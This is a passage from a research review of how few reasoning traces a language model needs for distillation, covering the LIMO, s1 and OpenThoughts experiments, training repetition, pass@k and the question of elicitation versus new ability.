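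The student averaged 17.1% after training on 20 traces and 19.3% after training on 50. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which is more than twice the student's size and does not write long traces, averaged 11.7%. When the team put the same 20 traces in the prompt instead of training on them, the base model scored only 5.4%.

The finding that 20 examples are enough depends on the standard used and on the student. Du and colleagues say that a student has entered "reasoning mode" once it clearly beats a much larger ordinary model. A score of 17% meets that standard but leaves most of the problems unsolved. The same training did not bring models of 7 and 14 billion parameters up to the standard. Size also mattered in the LIMO study, where students of 3 billion and 72 billion parameters scored 2.5% and 68.3% on AIME after identical training.

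The team also had an ordinary instruction-tuned model write solutions in the style of a reasoning model, but even with almost 5,000 of these, the student scored no better than 12%. Having a model add self-checks and wrong attempts afterwards did not help. Those solutions averaged only 1,200 to 1,400 tokens, so the low scores could be due to their short length.

It can't be the whole reason, because students did worse when people wrote the traces. Volunteers with a background in mathematics competitions wrote out their full thinking on the 50 problems, at around 3,000 tokens each. When this did not work, they revised the solutions three times, first adding headings such as "But wait..." where an approach failed, then adding a section on simple special cases, and finally reordering the steps to match how someone would discover them. Students trained on the four versions averaged 5.5%, 5.0%,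 3.9% and 4.5%, even though the traces were long and included false starts. Du and colleagues suspect that the traces were hard to learn from because they mixed several people's styles, which would fit the evidence that wording matters separately from structure. Nobody has tested this by having one person write all 50.

### Ten short solutions

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only ten examples, which were ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than long traces. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, and the teacher was the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The team also damaged the examples in several ways. The table gives the student's average on five mathematics tests. The team left out the AIME because they considered it too small to be reliable.

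| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.8 |
| Intact | 64.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 62.6 |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Reasoning and solution mismatched | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Wrong answers reduced the student's gain by about 6% and disordered steps reduced it by 44%, a similar ranking to the one in the Berkeley experiments with long traces. The results hardly depend on which ten examples are used. Over five random draws, the student averaged 81.0% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

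Yang and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a format and no new mathematics. That is almost certainly right for ten examples, and their other results support it. When they increased the number of examples per source from 2 to 10, the average on four tests rose from 62.4 to 65.3, but with larger numbers, up to 2,500 per source, it never rose above 64.2. Models with less mathematics to draw on gained little. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9 to 10.2 and Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6 to 11.2. Qwen2.5-Math-72B did not gain at all, perhaps because it already wrote its answers in the expected format.

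This saturation shouldn't be assumed for long traces, though. A base model that can solve a problem may still fail the test because it rambles or doesn't mark its answer, and ten examples are enough to fix that. Learning to write a long chain of thought is a bigger change. When Yang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher, ten of its long traces helped the 7-billion-parameter student less than ten short solutions did. LIMO's student was still improving on AIME at 2,000 examples.

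### Careful choice against random choice

LIMO and s1 both credit their results to careful selection, and s1's comparison with random examples partly supports this. But s1 favoured hard questions and long traces, so the thousand random examples were presumably easier and had shorter traces. Isolating the effect of problem choice requires comparing sets with traces of the same length.

Du and colleagues did so on a small scale. They had sampled 512 solutions for each of their 50 problems, so they could build sets of 50 traces that differed in one respect. The sets averaged about 3,300 to 3,800 tokens per trace, except in the last two rows.

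| Set of 50 traces | Average accuracy | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 problems, one correct trace each | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| 10 problems, five traces each | 21.2 | 33.2 |
| Easy problems | 21.2 | 31.6 |
| Medium problems | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| Hard problems | 19.4 | 35.9 |
| Wrong final answers | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| Ten commonest reasoning phrases removed | 18.7 | 33.2 |
| Traces of about 2,400 tokens | 19.7 | 27.0 |
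| Traces of about 7,900 tokens | 22.3 | 37.1 |

With 256 test problems, the standard error of each average is up to 2.5 points, so none of the differences in the first column is strong evidence of an effect. Training on hard problems may have helped in the majority vote, where it scored 4 points higher than training on easy ones. The clearest trend is with length, but it is modest. Fifty traces may be too few to reveal an effect from the choice of problems, since a set that small cannot cover many topics. Still, the table does not support the large effects of difficulty and diversity in the s1 and LIMO studies. Removing phrases such as "but wait" also made almost no difference, which casts some doubt on LIMO's scoring program, in which word counts make up 70% of the score.

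Shen and colleagues reached a similar view of difficulty with instruction-tuned students of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They compared single hard problems with pairs of unrelated easy ones, such as a question about shoeing horses followed by one about packing hot dogs, to keep the traces similar in length. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on either set. They then varied trace length while holding difficulty constant, with 300 examples per set. Lengthening the traces from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens raised MATH-500 scores from 87.6% to almost 93% and GPQA Diamond scores from 56.9% to over 63%.

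Based on this, they built Long1K, in which 800 of the 1,000 examples each consist of two mathematics problems from OpenThoughts joined end to end. They picked the pairs at random, apart from aiming for about 32,000 tokens per pair. The student scored 95.6% on MATH-500, 50.7% on the 2024 AIME and 53.3% on the 2025 AIME. In the same table, the first LIMO student, trained on 817 problems chosen by an elaborate filter, scored 94.8%, 57.1% and 49.3%, so the random pairs did about as well. However, Long1K is small only in its number of examples. Its 800 pairs total about 26 million tokens, as much text as about 4,200 of DeepSeek's mathematics traces.

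Selecting traces by length alone is not enough either. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a student on the 1,000 longest traces in their pool. It matched the best score on GPQA Diamond (59.6%) but scored 90.4% on MATH-500, lower than the student trained on s1K. It probably also did worse on AIME, where the interval for the difference runs from −36.7 to 0.0. The longest traces in a pool may be those in which the teacher made little progress, or may come mostly from a few fields. Shen and colleagues avoided the first problem by joining traces that had each reached a verified answer.

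The teacher may matter as much as the choice of problems. In a follow-up called s1.1, the s1 team kept its 1,000 questions and replaced Gemini's traces with R1's. In Shen and colleagues' table, the new traces raised the 2024 AIME score from 50.0% to 64.7% and the 2025 score from 26.7% to 49.3%, although MATH-500 fell from 92.6% to 89.0%. The two sets of scores come from different evaluations, but the AIME gains are at least as large as s1K's advantage over random questions.

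None of these studies ran the comparison that would settle how much LIMO's filter helped. That experiment would train students with LIMO's settings on several random sets of 800 correct traces, drawn from the same teachers and with the same spread of lengths as LIMO's. If those students averaged 60% on AIME, the filter would have added very little.

### What the filtering cost

The figures of 800 examples and 7 GPU-hours leave out the work of choosing the examples. For LIMO, a model had to attempt tens of millions of problems at least once. The second filter used 32 long attempts per problem, or 68,000 for the 2,125 problems that passed. The team does not say how many failed. If one problem in ten passed, the filter would have needed 680,000 long traces, not far short of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its students.

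The model that did this filtering was one of those students. It has the same number of parameters as LIMO and scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, 9 points more than LIMO. So a developer who could run LIMO's filter already had a model that was better on that test and had been trained on a thousand times as many examples. This doesn't count against the hypothesis, which is about how much a student needs to see, but it does count against treating LIMO as a way to build a reasoning model from scratch with few examples.

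In the s1 study, the team had Gemini write all 59,000 traces before discarding 58,000 of them. They also ran two Qwen models on about 50,000 questions and had Claude grade the attempts. The reduction from 394 GPU-hours to 7 applies only to the final training run. Even the 50 traces in Du and colleagues' study came from a pool of 25,600.

Both teams published their datasets, so later researchers don't have to repeat this work. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained several students on LIMO's 817 problems to study which segments of a trace matter, which would have taken far more compute with 100,000. For a developer in a field with no such dataset, a random sample of long traces is the sensible first attempt, since it needs no filter and may work nearly as well as a chosen set of the same length.

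## More examples or more passes over the same ones

Teams that train on small sets usually go through them many times. LIMO's student made 15 passes over its 800 examples and s1's made five passes over 1,000, whereas DeepSeek's students made only two or three over about 800,000. A comparison between a small set and a large one can therefore turn out to be a comparison between training schedules. The number of times that training adjusts the student's weights is

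updates = examples × passes / batch size

where the batch size is the number of examples that the student processes for each update. With a tenth of the examples and ten times the passes, a student gets the same number of updates for roughly the same computing cost.

### A fixed budget of updates

Kopiczko and colleagues used this trade-off to separate the effect of new traces from the effect of more training. They built nested sets of 200 to 51,200 long traces from a public collection that covers mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. They trained base versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on these sets for 1 to 256 passes. The batch size was one, so the number of updates was traces times passes, and they capped it at 51,200. Each run started from the base model and had its own learning-rate schedule.

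In a grid of set sizes against passes, runs on the same diagonal have the same number of updates. The table shows most of the longest diagonal. The student processes 51,200 traces in every row, ranging from 51,200 different traces seen once in the first row to 400 traces seen 128 times each in the last. The scores are average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and GPQA. Token accuracy, given here for Olmo3-7B, is the share of tokens in a sample of training traces where the student's top prediction matches the teacher's token.

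| Traces × passes | Olmo3-7B | Its token accuracy | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 25,600 × 2 | 22.6 | 78.8 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 12,800 × 4 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 × 32 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 800 × 64 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

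On the individual tests, Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes over 400 traces than after one pass over 51,200. Each figure comes from a single training run, but all three students improve at every step from one pass to eight, which is unlikely to be chance. The team used the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over 51,200 traces, so it did not favour the small sets.

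Accuracy stops rising at about the point where the student has memorised its training traces. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using token accuracy to decide when to stop adding passes. This works well for Olmo3-7B, whose scores stay flat from 16 passes onwards. Qwen3-4B, the smallest student, peaked at eight passes with a token accuracy of 96.1%, so training it until token accuracy reached 100% would take too many passes. By 128 passes it had lost more than half of its peak score. The decline could be due to too much repetition or to too few different traces, because the number of passes rises along a diagonal as the number of traces falls.

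Test scores improved with more passes even though the loss on held-out traces rose substantially, which is usually a sign of overfitting. Repetition also did no extra damage to general knowledge. Olmo3-7B's MMLU score fell less after many passes over 200 traces than after the same number of updates on new traces.

However, sixteen passes over all 51,200 traces would take 819,200 updates, sixteen times the cap, so nobody knows how well a student trained that way would have done. The experiment shows that repetition is the better use of a fixed amount of computation, but not that 400 traces contain everything a student could learn from 51,200. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight passes over 2,500 traces beat one pass over 20,000 with the same number of updates, but that eight passes over all 20,000, with a batch eight times as large,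 did best.

### How much of the gain is learning to finish

The students trained for one pass usually failed to finish their responses. Averaged over the three tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses before the 30,000-token limit after one pass and 89% after 32 passes. No training trace was longer than 10,000 tokens, so a response that reaches 30,000 is probably repeating itself.

Unfinished responses count as wrong, so Kopiczko and colleagues measured separately how often Olmo3-7B finished its responses and how often it answered correctly on GPQA, using four responses to each of 198 questions.

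| Traces × passes | Finished | Correct, all responses | Correct, finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 12,800 × 4 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 3,200 × 16 | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

The team's main results show the same pattern, with lower GPQA scores for the three settings (11.5%, 20.2% and 34.0%), presumably from a separate evaluation. Accuracy tripled, but finished responses were no more likely to be right. If the first student had finished 98.6% of its responses and got 43% of those right, it would have scored 42%, slightly more than the student that made 16 passes. On these figures, learning to finish could explain the whole gain.

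That is probably too harsh on the longer schedule, because the responses that a poorly trained student finishes are likely to be on the easier questions. The averages over all three tests show the same pattern. After one pass over 51,200 traces, the student scored 17%, and if it finished 24% of its responses, about 70% of the finished ones were right. After 32 passes over 1,600 traces, it scored 39% and finished 89%, so about 44% of the finished ones were right. A student that starts finishing its responses to hard problems will get many of them wrong, so its accuracy on finished responses can fall even as its reasoning improves.

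A student that has only learned to finish its responses can also score higher on GPQA, because guesses are often correct there. Guesses are rarely correct on the 2024 AIME, but Olmo3-7B's score still rose from 17.7% with one pass to 42.3% with 16. The team doesn't break down the AIME results by whether responses finished, so we don't know how much of the gain came from finishing more often and how much from better reasoning.

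One pass teaches a student surprisingly little about stopping. Every row of the first table contains 51,200 endings, so the students that made many passes got no more practice at ending a trace. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem, but they found that students became more certain of each next token as the number of passes increased. A more certain student may stray less from the kind of text it was trained on, and so be less likely to get lost over thousands of tokens, but no experiment has tested this.

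### New solutions to old problems

If a teacher solves each problem several times, a student can train on the same problem repeatedly without repeating a trace. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* tests this by varying the number of problems while holding the total number of attempts at 64,000. At one extreme, the teacher, Qwen3-4B, attempted 500 problems 128 times each, and at the other it attempted 16,000 problems four times each. The researchers kept the correct traces and trained four students on each set.

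Choosing between more examples and more passes over the same ones made almost no difference to scores. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% on five mathematics tests whether it was trained on 500 problems or 16,000. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores at those two sizes were within 0.3 points of each other, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 1.2 points higher with 500 problems. Four settings in between gave similar scores.

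This does not show that a small amount of text is enough. If the teacher was right about as often as in the same team's other experiments, roughly 30,000 correct traces remained, or about 60 different solutions to each of the 500 problems. Kopiczko and colleagues' smallest sets had only a few hundred traces, and the student trained on the same tokens in every pass. A student can memorise 400 traces word for word, but with 60 solutions to a problem it has to fit different routes to the same answer. Kopiczko and colleagues' results therefore support using fewer traces when the number of updates is fixed, while the 500-problem experiment supports using fewer problems when the number of traces is fixed.

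The traces in the experiment with 500 problems were also short, as in most of that team's work. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *OpenThoughts*, using long traces from DeepSeek-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 traces for science questions, with either one answer to each of 31,600 questions or 16 answers to each of about 2,000. When exact duplicate questions were removed, the average score over eight tests was 35.0% with one answer per question and 36.2% with 16. The standard errors are about half a percentage point, so the smaller set of questions did at least as well. In mathematics, four answers per question worked best and 16 came second.

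### What larger sets add

Several results, including some from the repetition study itself, suggest that collecting more than a few hundred traces can still help. Kopiczko and colleagues reran part of their grid with mathematics traces from two teachers of very different sizes. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, Olmo3-7B averaged 26.1% after 16 passes over 400 traces and 35.5% after 16 passes over 1,600. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, the same increase in traces raised the average only from 20.6% to 20.8%. More traces helped when the teacher was good, although the student with 1,600 traces also got four times as many updates.

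The same problem affects the curve from Berkeley, where Li and colleagues saw scores rise as the training set grew from 4,000 to 64,000 traces. If each student made three passes, as in the team's earlier work, the one with 4,000 traces got about 125 updates and the one with 64,000 got 2,000. Some of the rise could then come from longer training, and more passes might have helped the students with smaller sets catch up.

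The largest scaling study is the OpenThoughts project, an open effort to build training sets for reasoning models. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers, then built a set of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores before training, after training on 100,000 of the examples, and after training on all of them.

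| Test | Untrained | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (2023–24) | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

The extra 1.1 million examples barely changed the MATH-500 score but added 12 points on the 2025 AIME and 21 on LiveCodeBench. A researcher looking only at MATH-500 could have concluded that 100,000 examples were enough. The 2025 AIME is the more trustworthy of the two AIME results because the team did not use that test until it had settled on its method.

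Large sets also greatly improved a weaker student. After training on the same 100,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 0.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH-500. Llama students had gained little in several experiments with small sets, so the number of examples required probably depends on how much the student could do beforehand.

Guha and colleagues trained on small sets for more passes, with 13 for those under 1,000 examples and five for those above about 3,000, but larger sets still got more updates. A set of 316 examples got about 130 updates, and the full set got up to 12,000, about twelve times as many as the set of 100,000. Some of the improvement in the scaling curve may therefore come from the extra updates rather than the new examples. The team did not train on the set of 100,000 for 60 passes, which would match the full set's updates. In Kopiczko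 and colleagues' grid, repetition stopped helping well before 60 passes, which suggests that the smaller set would not have caught up completely.

More data brings only slow gains once a set is fairly large. In one of the OpenThoughts experiments on mathematics questions, doubling the set from 31,600 answers to 63,200 raised the average score on eight tests from 41.6% to 41.9%. If the team used its usual settings, the larger set also had a larger batch and so fewer updates, which may hide part of the benefit. The curves of score against set size also have dips and jumps that the team could not fully explain by retraining and retesting the models, so a flat stretch between two sizes is weak evidence of a plateau.

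### What "a few hundred examples" means in updates

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much training a student has had. Counting repeats, LIMO's student processed 12,000 traces, Kopiczko and colleagues' best students processed 51,200, and the student trained on the full OpenThoughts set processed six million. A few hundred examples are enough for a large improvement if the student goes through them perhaps ten to thirty times. Olmo3-7B averaged 26.1% after 16 passes over 400 traces from Qwen3-8B, but only 10.6% after one pass over 6,400.

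For the same reason, a large training set may lose to a small one only because the student made too few passes over it. To show that "less is more", researchers would need to train on each set for the number of passes that suits it best and report how many responses each student finishes. In the closest experiment so far, by Ren and colleagues, the larger set did better.

In fields where good traces are expensive, for example because experts must check them, a developer should train on the available traces repeatedly until token accuracy approaches 100%, and choose the number of passes by scores on real questions, not by the loss on held-out traces. If a capable teacher is cheap to run, the developer should next collect several solutions to each problem, which takes more computation but no new problems. OpenThoughts did this on a large scale, collecting 16 answers to each of about 75,000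 questions to produce 1.2 million examples.

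## Whether the student already had the ability

If repeated passes over a few hundred traces can sharply improve a student, the natural explanation is elicitation, meaning that the student already had the ability and only had to learn to use it. The best tests of this explanation examine what the student can do before it is trained on the traces.

### The elicitation hypothesis

Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the number of examples a model needs does not depend on how hard the task is, provided that the model learned enough mathematics in pretraining and the examples show the solving process in detail. They call such examples "cognitive templates". They suggest that training this way became possible only recently, because developers now put far more mathematics into pretraining. By their figures, Llama 3's pretraining data included 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about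 twice as much text as Llama 2 had on all subjects.

Yang (2026), a co-author of s1, goes further in the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, arguing that a model can already reason before it sees s1's 1,000 examples and that training on them only gets it to write that reasoning out step by step. On this view, no later training can bring out an ability that the model didn't acquire in pretraining. Yang takes the many wrong answers in s1's training set as a sign that the student learned patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers.

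The claim that the student already knew the mathematics is weaker than the claim that it could already reason at length with it, and the evidence for the two differs. Yang infers the stronger claim from the small number of examples, but that isn't enough to establish it, because a few examples can teach a new skill to a learner who has the prerequisites. A child who knows arithmetic, for instance, can learn long division from a handful of worked examples.

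The first of LIMO's conditions also needs an independent test. Without one, anyone could explain a student's failure to improve by saying that it lacked the knowledge, and no result could count against the hypothesis.

### Older and newer starting models

Ye and colleagues tried to test that condition by training two models on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have the same size and architecture, but the newer one had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and programming. After training, the older model scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the newer one scored 57.1% and 94.8%. Even after training, the older model scored 19 points lower on MATH-500 than the newer model had before training.

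Pretraining matters a lot, but the comparison fits the weaker claim and the long-division story equally well, since a student without the prerequisites would fail in both cases. Ye and colleagues also do not report the older model's scores before training, so we cannot tell how much it gained from the traces.

### Many attempts by the untrained student

If an ability is present but rarely used, it should show up when the untrained student tries a problem many times. Li and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts per OlympiadBench problem from several untrained models and had a perfect checker pick out a correct attempt whenever there was one. This is best-of-N sampling, which measures the same thing as pass@k when the checker is perfect. They then trained the models on 17,000 traces from R1. One attempt by a trained student solved about as many problems as 2 to 16 attempts before training.

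Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from the traces. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and training on the traces barely improved it. Gemma2-27B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed a similar pattern. We would expect this if traces mainly make a student's occasional successes more frequent, but a model that almost never succeeds may also be harder to teach.

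The comparison is uneven because each student had an advantage. The trained student used much more computation per attempt, since a long trace is much longer than an ordinary answer. In a related experiment, training on QwQ's traces raised the average length of OlympiadBench responses from 1,275 tokens to 8,616, so one trained attempt used nearly as many tokens as seven untrained ones. The untrained student, however, had a perfect checker to choose among its answers. The trained student had to settle on an answer alone, and much of the purpose of a long chain of thought is to recognise which of several attempts is right.

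Equal totals also do not show that the two students solved the same problems. For that, the trained student needs many attempts too.

### How pass@k separates sharpening from new ability

If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, the student solves each of the first six with probability 0.1 and never solves the other four. Training could sharpen the student, raising the first six to 0.6 and leaving the other four at zero, or extend it, raising the first six to 0.5 and the other four to 0.15. The average score on a single attempt is 36% in both cases, but if the student gets several attempts at each problem and only one has to succeed, the extended student scores higher.

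| Student | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 34 | 60 |
| Sharpened | 36 | 60 | 60 |
| Extended | 36 | 89 | 100 |

The untrained student eventually catches up with the sharpened one, but never with the extended one.

Pass@k becomes misleading at large k. On the AIME, a blind guess is correct about once in a thousand attempts, so a student that only guessed would still "solve" 64% of the problems if given 1,024 attempts at each. On a four-option test such as GPQA, it would "solve" 99% of the questions with only 16 guesses at each.

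We can also make the opposite error and miss an ability the student already had. A student with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 64 attempts in a row about 94% of the time. If training raises that chance to a half, the change counts as sharpening under pass@k at a large enough k, though anyone using the model would call it a new ability. Whether training elicited the ability or taught it therefore depends partly on how many attempts we count.

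### Whether distillation adds solvable problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning and to one distilled model. Reinforcement learning looked like sharpening, because the trained models were ahead at k = 1 but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

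Distillation gave the opposite result. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every value of k. The team concludes that distillation gives the student new reasoning patterns from the teacher and expands the range of problems it can solve.

To check how much guessing affected their results, they read the base models' rare successes by hand. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that a base model solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The same was true for five out of six AIME problems, with a seventh case unclear. Guessing therefore explains few of the base models' successes, at least on these problems.

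The distillation result is only one comparison, and DeepSeek had trained that student on about 800,000 examples, so it is weak evidence of what a few hundred can do. The attempts also differed in length, as in the Berkeley comparison. If the distilled student wrote several times as much per attempt, a fair comparison would have given the base model several times as many attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) concludes instead that distillation widens the set of problems a model can solve when it adds new knowledge, and not through new reasoning patterns. The researchers compared a base model, DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and their own student, trained only on questions the base model could sometimes answer correctly. Their conclusion favours the view that small training sets elicit abilities the student already had, because such sets have little room for new knowledge.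 But DeepSeek's student was also trained on a vast amount of data, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of new knowledge from that of more practice.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* reports results for more students, trained on about 22,000 fairly short traces with correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

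| Student | Average, before | Average, after | pass@16, before | pass@16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 50.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 49.3 | 60.7 |

The smallest student averaged 6.9% before training but solved half of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so it could already sometimes solve most of the problems it could solve after training. For the three Qwen students, pass@16 rose much less than average accuracy, which suggests a good deal of sharpening. For Llama, the two gains are almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7 points. Llama may have learned more that was new to it, or its chance of solving many of the problems before training may have been too low to show up in 16 attempts.

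The researchers also trained students on the same traces with the −p loss, which gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. This produced two students with nearly equal averages but different coverage. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 39.2% with the usual loss and 39.1% with −p. Its pass@16 was 58.7% before training and rose to 66.1% with the usual loss, but only to 59.6% with −p. A student can evidently raise its average by 21 points while solving hardly any additional problems. The extra coverage seems to come from the low-probability tokens, where a teacher's text differs most from what the student would have written.

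Training on traces with wrong answers widened coverage nearly as much as training on traces with correct ones. With the wrong-answer traces, Qwen3-4B-Base reached a pass@16 of 69.5% and Llama reached 59.8%. These traces contain no correct final answers to memorise, so if the gain came from new knowledge, it must have been knowledge of the methods in the steps.

### Training on problems the student can already solve

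The same study tried to rule out new problem-specific knowledge by choosing training problems that the students could already solve. Before training, two students attempted about 17,000 problems eight times each, and the researchers kept only the problems that each student solved at least seven times. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. The teacher then solved these problems repeatedly to produce about as many traces as in the usual training set, which came from 3,000 random problems.

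Students trained on the easy problems improved almost as much as students trained on the random ones. They could already answer the easy problems, so they cannot have gained much from learning the answers. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, was smaller than either student, so it is unlikely to have taught them much new mathematics.

This is good evidence for the weaker claim, that the students already had the mathematics. It leaves the stronger claim open, because a trace for an easy problem can still demonstrate a way of working that the student lacks. The obvious control would be to train each student on its own correct solutions to the same problems. If that worked equally well, the teacher would have contributed nothing beyond selecting correct solutions. Sharpening improves average accuracy more than other measures, so pass@k scores for both sets would make the experiment more informative. The traces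 were also short, so the experiment should be repeated with long ones.

### Steering the untrained model

Another way to look for an unused ability is to change the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) does this with nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. The method has three stages.

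1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activity for each sentence it wrote, then used a small neural network to sort the sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activity that pushes it towards the tokens the reasoning model would choose. Adding this direction is called steering.
3. In the test, the base model writes the response. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determines which kind of step is due, and the matching direction is added to the base model's activity.

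The share of the gap that this hybrid closes is

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, and the hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering 60% of the gap. Across four such pairs of models and three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average, although steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens. The learned directions themselves matter, because the hybrid did worse than the base model when the researchers replaced them with random ones of the same size.

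Steering mostly failed with DeepSeek's distilled students. On MATH-500, the base model scored 61.0%, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 97.5%, and their hybrid scored 66.4%, recovering 15% of the gap. The average recovery across four distilled students was 11%, and the hybrids for the two smallest recovered essentially none of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. The title of their paper therefore describes only reinforcement learning.

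This agrees with the pass@k results, and the agreement adds some support because the methods have so little in common. Recovery was also higher for the larger distilled students, at nearly 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. If larger base models contain more of a teacher's repertoire, that would help explain why small training sets improve them so much more.

Low recovery is weaker evidence than high recovery. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed the right directions. Distillation also changes a model's wording, and a dozen directions may not be enough to change both a base model's style and how it reasons. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts probably stays closer to the base model's style, which would make it easier for the base model to imitate.

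*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) suggests an answer between "already had the ability" and "learned it from nothing". The study extracted a direction associated with backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding one taken from the reasoning model itself. Adding either direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The base model thus already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only training connected it to the behaviour.

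### Test problems in the pretraining data

A third possibility is that the student may have seen the test problems during pretraining, in which case the traces could be helping it recall answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by cutting off the ends of test questions and asking models to continue. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of them. Given only the first 80%, it still answered 63.8% correctly. The paper also found strong signs of contamination for the AMC and the 2024 AIME, and similar results for Qwen3.

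Contamination would make the case for elicitation look stronger than it is. It raises the untrained model's pass@k, because a model that has partly memorized an answer will produce it in some of its attempts. It could also explain why false arithmetic in the training traces does so little harm, since a student that recalls the answer does not need to calculate it. And it may account for part of the difference between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 in the LIMO study.

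Later exams provide the best check for recall, and the 2026 AIME took place after the release of all four students in the table of pass@16 scores. Training on correct traces raised their combined average on that exam from 1.3% to 5.5%, and training on wrong ones raised it to 5.6%. On the 2024 AIME, correct traces raised the same students' average from 2.9% to 8.0%. If recall produced most of the gain, the gain should have nearly disappeared on the 2026 exam, but it shrank only from about 5 points to 4.

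LIMO's first student also did well on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than Qwen2.5. Ye and colleagues also tested it on recent Chinese exams to limit contamination. On the 2024 national high-school league competition, its score rose from 27.3% before training to 75.4% after. These gains therefore don't come mainly from remembering old test problems.

Findings about distillation differ in how far they depend on Qwen2.5.

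| Finding | Main student | Support from other model families, new exams or generated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer traces keep most of the gain | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Llama and Olmo students; 2026 AIME |
| A few hundred long traces bring a large gain | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Olmo student; 2025 AIME |
| Ten short solutions bring a large gain | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Little gain for Llama and DeepSeek-Math |
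| Shuffled steps do harm | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Small models trained from scratch on generated arithmetic |
| Random digits do little harm up to 70% | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None |
| Already-solved problems are enough | Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base | None |

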